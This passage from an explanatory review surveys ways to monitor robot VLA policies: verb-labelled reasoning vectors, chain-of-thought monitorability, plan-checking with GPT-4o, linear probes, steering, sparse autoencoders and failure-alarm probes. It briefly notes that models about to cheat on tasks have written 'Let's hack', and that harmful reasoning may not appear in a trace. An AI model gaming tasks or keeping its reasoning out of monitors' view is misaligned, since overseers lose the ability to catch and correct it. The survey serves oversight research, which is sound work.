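The thoughts are still unreadable. The decoder runs on the robot, but it outputs another set of vectors. To get some idea of their content, Wu and colleagues reduced them to two dimensions and plotted them over time. In one trial, the robot had to put green socks in a basket, and a person first threw other objects onto the empty table. The plotted point stayed in one region until the green socks appeared, then jumped to another. When someone moved the socks from left to right during an attempt, the point moved toward the region it had occupied in trials with the socks on the right.

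A supervisor could use such a plot to see when the policy's reasoning changes, but would need earlier trials with known causes to interpret the change. If no earlier trial included a hand in the drawer, the supervisor couldn't tell from the plot that a hand had caused a jump. The point might also not move at all. It didn't move for objects that were irrelevant to the sock task, so if the policy treated the hand as irrelevant too, the plot would look the same as it would for an empty drawer.

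### A verb for each vector

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Words*, bring some language back. They agree that a verb such as "rotate" is too vague to guide a movement by itself, but they also find that vectors without any labels lack structure. Turning a key and turning a screwdriver may produce quite different vectors, though the skill is similar. Their policy, PhysWord, therefore ties each reasoning vector to one of 16 verbs:

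- for movement, approach and move;
- for manipulation, pick, place, flip, rotate, toggle, open, close, push, pull, insert, press, click, strike and hand over.

PhysWord computes 16 actions per call and predicts a verb for every fourth one, separately for each hand. For the mug, the right hand's series might be "move, move, place, place". Each verb comes from a vector that has to yield the correct verb and also point in the same direction as the features of the camera image at that future moment. Where the robot has touch sensors, a second vector does the same for the expected contact. The action part of the model has access to all these vectors, along with the images and the instruction.

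The policy succeeded more often when it learned both the verbs and the image features than when it learned either alone. On LIBERO's long tasks, its success rate was 97.4% with only the verbs, 97.0% with only the image features and 99.6% with both. On a simulated task of putting a bottle on a shelf, the success rates were 77%, 77% and 87%. Starting the verbs from their pretrained meaning in the language model also helped. In the version that predicts both sight and touch, success on the bottle task fell from 93% to 89% when the verbs started from random values instead.

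The touch vectors contain information that the robot can use. When PhysWord used its own predicted touch features in place of real sensor readings, its average success on eight simulated tasks fell only from 90.3% to 89%.

Unlike the text from Fast-ThinkAct's verbalizer, the verbs need no separate decoder. PhysWord predicts them on every call, so logging them takes almost no extra computation. Each verb comes from the same vector as the information for the action, and the model takes each predicted verb as input before it predicts the next. The verbs are therefore part of the computation that leads to the action, but the action part can still ignore them and rely on the rest of the vector or on the images.

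Liu and colleagues checked the verbs against labels from a GPT model on 2,000 frames from physical robots, and the two matched in 90.5% of frames. The test covered only four verbs (approach, move, pick and place), and a GPT model had also labeled the training data, so some of the agreement may reflect shared labeling biases. The agreement also doesn't show that the verbs influence the robot's movement. In driving, ORION and AutoVLA produced text that matched the path but had little influence on it. An engineer could test for influence by overwriting "place" with "pick" and checking whether the gripper still opens.

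Even if the verbs do steer the arm, they leave out most of what a written trace can contain, including the names of objects and the reasons for actions. None of the 16 verbs means stopping or waiting, so when a hand enters the drawer, PhysWord's log might read "move, place" whether the arm halts or continues. Liu and colleagues note that developers can add verbs by starting from the language model's own vector for the new word. "Wait" would be an obvious candidate, provided the training data also contained recordings of a robot waiting for a person's hand to leave.

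## Other ways to see what the robot is computing, and their cost in time

PhysWord's verbs give a supervisor far less to read than a chatbot's reasoning text, which some researchers now regard as a safety tool worth protecting. Whether robot developers should protect their robots' readable reasoning depends on how much of the argument for chatbots applies to robots, and on what else could show a supervisor what a robot is about to do and why.

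### The argument for readable reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for monitoring a model's written reasoning. It is a position paper by some 40 researchers, many at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its argument has three premises: some of a model's reasoning must pass through text, the text is informative, and someone reads it.

The first premise follows from the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind chatbots and most VLAs. During one run, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late result in an early layer, the model has to write a token and read it back. The number of layers therefore limits how many consecutive reasoning steps the model can do without writing, and a hard enough task forces it to use text as working memory. Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't have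 to, but Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring less reliable where it depends on that tendency.

The second premise rests on how developers train chatbots. They learn from human writing, so they tend to use words in the ordinary way. Developers then reward mainly the final answer, which puts little direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. Models that were about to cheat on a task have written phrases such as "Let's hack". As for the third premise, another program usually reads the reasoning and can block an action or pass it to a person.

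Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning text fragile. Training that text directly, penalizing its length, or replacing words with continuous vectors could make monitoring harder. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards and accidental grading of the reasoning to these threats.

### How much of it holds for a robot

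The first premise mostly fails for robots. Lowering a mug into a drawer doesn't take a long chain of reasoning, and TacitVLA did about as well as a policy that read its own text. Many VLAs can also compute in sequence without words, because the action expert feeds the result of each round into the next. The premise holds best where the text serves as memory, like TacitVLA's ledger of button presses. But a supervisor also wants to know why the robot is about to move, and a ledger of past actions doesn't record that.

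*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses how to base a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, on monitoring a model's written reasoning. The developer would have to establish that the model can't cause a catastrophe without that reasoning. A robot arm can't meet the equivalent standard for injuries, because it needs no reasoning to press a mug onto a person's hand.

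The second premise holds in part. Robot reasoning traces are short and follow a template, and policies learn them from labels that another model wrote. Korbak and colleagues warn about training reasoning text directly in this way, which is the normal method for robots. A reader can still learn about the scene and the next movement from the text, but it is a poor source for anything the labels left out.

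*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to score a chain of thought on legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same result). A robot's trace would probably score well on legibility and badly on coverage, since nobody could work out an arm's exact movement from "move right". The paper advises developers not to train on these scores, because a model could learn to raise them without becoming easier to monitor.

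Time is the main obstacle to the third premise. A person needs about a minute to read a trace of 350 tokens, and a robot may generate a new one every few seconds or faster. People can read such traces after an accident, but only a fast program can keep up with them while the robot is moving.

### Checking the movement against the plan

A program has an easier job if it reads only a short plan, once per subtask. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method that uses the plan to choose between possible movements. The policy is a version of the VLA π0 that, like OneTwoVLA, decides when to write.

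1. The policy writes the steps of the task, the steps it has finished and the next subtask, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten candidate movements for that subtask. They differ because the action expert starts from random noise.
3. A simulator plays out each candidate until the policy signals that it wants to write again.
4. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, compares images of the result with the subtask and answers yes or no.
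5. The robot executes the first candidate that passes.

The researchers tested the method on the long tasks in LIBERO and on variations of them. The table shows success rates for policies trained on the largest of their three datasets.

| Test | π0 without text | With text, unchecked | With text and SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instruction | 73% | 86% | 95% |
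| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or swapped | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera position | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of known skills | 16% | 38% | 53% |

Each figure covers at least 500 attempts, so chance can't explain the gains from checking. But SEAL can only choose among the movements the policy generates. With the smallest training dataset, success on new combinations was 18% without checking and 16% with it, presumably because few of the candidate movements were good.

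All the tests took place in simulation, which helped the method a great deal. The robot acted in the same simulator that predicted each outcome, so every prediction was exact. Once a candidate passed, the program continued from the state in which that candidate had ended, so the policy in effect had up to ten tries at each subtask and kept one that GPT-4o judged successful. A physical robot would need a learned model of the world or a digital copy of its surroundings, and errors in either would reduce the gain.

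The reported latency rises from 147 ms per step with one candidate to 347 ms with ten, of which checking takes 163 ms. Yet each answer from GPT-4o takes 7 to 10 seconds. These figures are consistent if the program waits for about one answer per subtask and the reported latency averages that wait over 40 to 60 steps. A physical robot would then stand still for several seconds before each subtask. Karnik and colleagues' TRUST, which corrects the text instead of selecting the movement, takes seconds per step.

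SEAL needs the plan to judge the outcome against. One line per subtask is enough, so a developer could drop the rest of the trace or have a different model write the line. The check also gives the text an influence it may not have inside the policy. If someone changed "pick up the soup" to "pick up the butter", different candidates would pass.

This influence has limits. If none of the ten candidates stops for a hand, no wording will stop the arm. If the plan is wrong, the check enforces it anyway. If the hand enters the drawer after the check, the robot carries out a movement that the program approved for an empty drawer. Wu and colleagues call the match between plan and outcome "faithfulness", but by Foutter and colleagues' definition it is agreement. The check can show that a movement should have the stated result, but not why the policy proposed it.

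### Reading and steering the internal vectors

A policy that writes nothing still computes internal vectors, and researchers can try to read those directly. The simplest tool is a linear probe. It estimates a quantity, such as the height of the gripper, from a vector x:

estimate = w · x + b

A researcher finds w and b by running the policy on recordings where the height is known and fitting the formula to the results. The policy already computes x to act, so the probe adds only one small multiplication.

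*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) fitted such probes to OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and a variant of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. The probes recovered information about both the robot's state and its next action, though generally more about the state. Their accuracy varied with the model, the dataset and the quantity being predicted.

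The researchers also used the probes to steer. Suppose the gripper should stay at least 10 cm above the table and the probe's estimate is 4 cm. The program then adds to the vector

u = (10 − 4) × w / ‖w‖²

which is the smallest change that raises the estimate to exactly 10. If the estimate is already within the limits, the program changes nothing. With π0.5, in LIBERO and on a physical arm, this kept the robot's behavior within the chosen limits more often without spoiling the task, and added about 1% to the computing time. In principle, a separate detector that found a hand in the drawer could raise the minimum height and keep the mug out, without the policy writing a word.

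Steering is also useful as evidence, because a successful probe doesn't show that the policy uses the information the probe finds. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that a probe on the late layers of five VLAs could identify the type of instruction the model had received, such as normal, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. The models' behavior often didn't reflect the difference. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. A supervisor could therefore use such a probe to detect that the robot had been told not to do a task, but couldn't rely on it to predict whether the robot would obey.

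Grant and colleagues tested what the vectors do by recording them during one task and inserting them while the robot attempted another. π0.5 then followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. Two other models did so in only 52% and 57% of episodes, so the result depends on the architecture. They also tested a physical arm, moving the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm before inserting the vectors. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, whereas it went to the new position without the insertion.

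The inserted vectors therefore specified a place on the table rather than an object. A probe labeled "reaching for the mug" may likewise be detecting "reaching for the spot where the mug usually stood", and the difference would be visible only when someone moved the mug.

A probe also finds only the quantity that its developer chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to avoid this. These networks learn to rebuild each vector from a few features out of a large set, and researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at when it is active. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of these networks and found features for 79 concepts to do with motion, objects and space. Their summary of related work reports that Swann and colleagues used such features to steer which object π0.5 picked up when it had no instruction.

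The features are less reliable than their names suggest. Removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information. A reconstruction can also look accurate but leave out information the robot needs. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's vectors over the steps of an action chunk before rebuilding them, the reconstruction still captured over 95% of the variation. But using it in the policy in place of the original vectors reduced the success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%.

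### Monitors that only raise an alarm

A supervisor who mainly needs to know when to intervene can settle for a simpler signal. In *Progress Probes*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to estimate how much of a task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They needed only recordings of successful attempts, because the label is just the share of the recording still to come. At time t, the monitor computes

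score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t / μ)

where μ is the average length of a successful attempt. If putting the mug away usually takes 100 steps, 40% should remain at step 60. If the probe's estimate is 70%, the score is 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a set threshold.

The researchers compared this monitor with others on 600 simulated attempts by π0.5, half of them failures. Some of these other monitors also read internal vectors, and some use only the images, the planned actions or a video of the robot. The table gives the probability that a monitor scores a random failed attempt above a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For the results on unfamiliar tasks, the researchers trained the monitors on three tasks and tested them on three others.

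| Monitor | What it watches | Time per check | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | Internal vectors | 0.026 ms | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| SAFE-MLP, also trained on failures | Internal vectors | 0.12 ms | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| FIPER, image part | How unusual the images are | 0.25 ms | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| FIPER, action part | How uncertain the planned actions are | 1.1 ms | 0.793 | 0.843 |
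| STAC | Planned actions | 0.40 ms | 0.477 | 0.482 |
| Robometer, retrained for these tasks | Video | 550 ms | 0.922 | not tested |

Robometer, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, takes more than twice the 250 ms window that Lu and colleagues had in LIBERO to run its check, although it could run in parallel with the policy on separate hardware. The other monitors add almost no time, far less than any written trace.

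The progress score depends partly on elapsed time. The term t / μ keeps growing, so if failed attempts run until time is up, their scores will rise regardless of the probe's output. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report how well elapsed time performs alone, but they trained the same kind of probe on other networks' vectors and scored it against the same t / μ. Those probes scored 0.61 to 0.88, compared with 0.93 for π0.5 in that test, so π0.5's own vectors seem to add information.

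A probe can score well overall and still detect failures late. With the threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, the progress probe had caught 19% of the failures halfway through the episode and 64% by the end. For example, a hand in the drawer might not slow the robot down until the mug touched it. The probe also depends on what the policy's vectors capture. On a physical arm, it did worse than chance at detecting spilled coffee beans. The beans take up little of the image, and the researchers suspect they barely changed the vectors. A version trained without that task did well on it, but neither result is reliable because there were only 20 attempts per task.

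Monitors of images and motion don't depend on the policy's text, so a detector that looks for people near the arm will still work if a developer caches that text, drops it or replaces it with vectors. For the hand in the drawer, such a detector is a better safeguard than any trace, provided it can stop the arm by itself. An image monitor that looks for anything unusual might also flag the hand, but the results for unfamiliar tasks suggest that it would flag many harmless things too. A monitor of action uncertainty would miss a wrong action if the policy's uncertainty about it was low.

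None of these monitors identifies the cause of an alarm. The log shows only that the robot fell behind or that its plans were uncertain, and a person still has to find out whether it misjudged the drawer, the mug or the instruction.

### Explaining a movement afterward

The policy or another model could write the reason for an action later, either during the movement, as TacitVLA does with its ledger, or on another computer after the task. The action then doesn't have to wait for the text. Fast-ThinkAct's verbalizer could likewise decode stored vectors after an accident.

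A capable model can write a plausible reason for almost any movement, as Gemini did when it labeled the training data for embodied chain-of-thought. Given an image of a hand and a record of an arm that stopped, the model will write that the arm stopped because of the hand, even if the arm stopped because it had reached the end of its path. Korbak and colleagues' first premise doesn't apply to these explanations, because text written after an action can't have been working memory for that action.

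Such an explanation is more useful as a guess that an engineer can test. If the explanation is that the arm stopped because of the hand, the engineer can erase the hand from the stored image and run the policy again with the same random noise in the action expert. If the arm still stops, the explanation is wrong. Manalu and colleagues erased objects from driving scenes in a similar way. The method takes many runs and careful image editing, but this work happens afterward, so it doesn't delay the robot.

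### What an unfaithful trace is still good for

Many robots barely use their written reasoning, but removing it still discards a way to detect mistakes about the scene or the goal. A trace can expose these mistakes even when the action doesn't depend on the words. In policies such as ZR-0, text and movement come from the same internal vectors, so if the trace describes a drawer as empty when a hand is in it, this suggests that those vectors may not represent the hand. A trace that names the wrong object can reveal a similar problem. Unlike a probe, a trace can also include something that nobody thought to look for, as far as its template and training allow.

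The warning would often be a false alarm. In one example from Karnik and colleagues, DeepThinkVLA generated text saying it was grasping a box of cream cheese while the arm was still moving toward it, and correcting the text hardly changed the movement. Such false claims were common in their test, yet the policy completed most of its tasks, so an alarm on every one would interrupt many attempts that were going well. Korbak and colleagues argue that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when a second try takes little time or effort. A robot could pause to take another image, for example. The delay would matter little if it were putting away a mug, but a great deal if it were catching one.

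A supervisor learns much less from a correct trace. Korbak and colleagues warn that reading a model's text can give a false sense of safety if the model doesn't need that text to do its task, because harmful reasoning may never appear in it. A robot's actions can also differ from a correct trace without any hidden motive. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the policy's plan correctly named the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese. A supervisor therefore still has to watch the arm, even when the trace is correct.
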